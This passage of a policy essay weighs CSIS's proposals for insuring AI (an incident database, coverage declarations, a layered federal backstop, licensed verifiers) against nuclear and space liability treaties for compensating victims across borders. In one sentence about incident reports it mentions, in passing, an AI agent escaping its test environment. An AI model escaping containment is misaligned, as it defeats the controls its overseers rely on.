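Using public money at all is harder to justify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that governments support compensation schemes for vaccines and nuclear power partly because vaccines and nuclear power benefit the public, and questions whether that reasoning extends to private AI. A backstop could also distort competition between countries. If China's state insurers covered Chinese developers for free, American companies would ask for the same, so an agreement should set a minimum fee that every member charges developers for cover.

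### CSIS's four proposals

CSIS wants to make AI easier to insure, and none of its four proposals depends on capping victims' claims.

The first is a federal database of AI incidents with two tracks, one for voluntary anonymous reports and one for compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would give insurers data on how often losses happen, which a liability cap does not provide. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, also want compulsory incident reporting. CSIS argues that reports would give attackers little help. That is plausible for a report about a chatbot that invents a refund policy, but much less so for one about an agent that escapes its test environment. If reports of the worst cases were suitably protected, an international version would be among the cheapest and most useful parts of an agreement.

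CSIS also wants American insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, map the gaps they leave, and make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring such declarations for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI openly, but their customers would at least learn this before an accident. The declarations would help businesses that use AI more than they would help frontier developers, who already know they lack cover.

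CSIS's third proposal is a federal backstop with layers like those in the Price-Anderson Act. Congress would prepare it now but introduce it in stages, and public money would be used only after the developer, its insurers and the industry had contributed. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop on its own. CSIS replies that the backstop would then cost nothing, but this overlooks the possibility that developers will take more risks as soon as the backstop is promised.

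Finally, CSIS proposes that governments license private organisations to verify AI systems. Connecticut will license up to five such organisations from July 2027, and passing verification will carry more weight as evidence in a lawsuit. The state university will advise whether Connecticut should recognise verifications from other states, which is a smaller version of the question governments face internationally.

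According to CSIS, Weil has objected that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but the developer still picks the verifier. Fathom, which promotes this kind of verifier, paid for the CSIS report.

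The database should come first, because regulators need it to judge exclusions and decide how large a backstop should be. Licensed verifiers could do some of the audits that an international agreement would recognise, provided governments assign them.

### Who pays victims in another member country

Under the nuclear conventions, the operator that caused the accident pays foreign victims. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened, and other members enforce the judgment. Courts may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence, as WNTI explains. Without a treaty between the two countries, victims first have to establish which court can hear the case, whose law applies and who is liable. A Japanese victim of a Chinese reactor accident would have to do so today.

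National laws can still offer different amounts depending on where the damage happens. Finland's nuclear operators have unlimited liability for damage in Finland but owe at most €1.2 billion for damage abroad. Sweden extends unlimited liability to its Nordic neighbours and to any country without nuclear installations, and offers other nuclear countries the same amount they would offer Sweden. Sweden's rule would suit an AI agreement, because countries that only buy AI would get full protection, and countries with frontier developers would get it if they offered the same.

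The nuclear rule on courts fits AI less well. A model might run in one country, take instructions from a second and shut down a hospital in a third. When the place of a nuclear accident is uncertain, the courts of the operator's country decide the case. Under that rule, an Australian hospital harmed by AI would often have to sue in California. It could collect there easily, but the lawsuit would be long and expensive. The hospital would do better with the rule that members enforce each other's judgments up to the cap, because it could then sue at home.

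In the $60 billion example, suppose that $15 billion of the losses were abroad. If every layer treated victims equally, those abroad would recover $12.5 billion, or 83%. But legislators might reserve the government's $20 billion for victims at home. The first $30 billion, from the insurers, the developer and the pool, would then cover half of everyone's losses, and the government's money would raise the share to 94% for victims at home while victims abroad stayed at 50%. An agreement that leaves this to national law is likely to produce something close to the second result.

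The countries could instead create a shared fund. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 90% of the fund comes from contributions based on how much nuclear power each member has, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). In January 2026 the members agreed that countries without reactors should pay nothing, which removed a barrier to joining and will cost the fund only about £4,000. Members of an AI agreement could make the same concession to countries without frontier developers.

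If the other countries shared a $20 billion layer in proportion to computing capacity, the United States would owe $15 billion, because it has about 75% of the world's total. Congress would be very unlikely to promise that much to foreign victims. The nuclear fund's $160 million is a more realistic guide to what governments will pay each other.

Tran sees rivalry between countries as the main obstacle to a global compensation scheme, but the United States and China are already parties to a liability treaty, the 1972 Space Liability Convention. It makes a country that launches an object liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. An AI agreement could apply a narrower version of this rule. If an auditor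 accredited by a government wrongly passed a model, that government would pay foreign victims whatever the developer, its insurers and the pool could not, up to a fixed sum. Governments would then have a financial reason to accredit only careful auditors.
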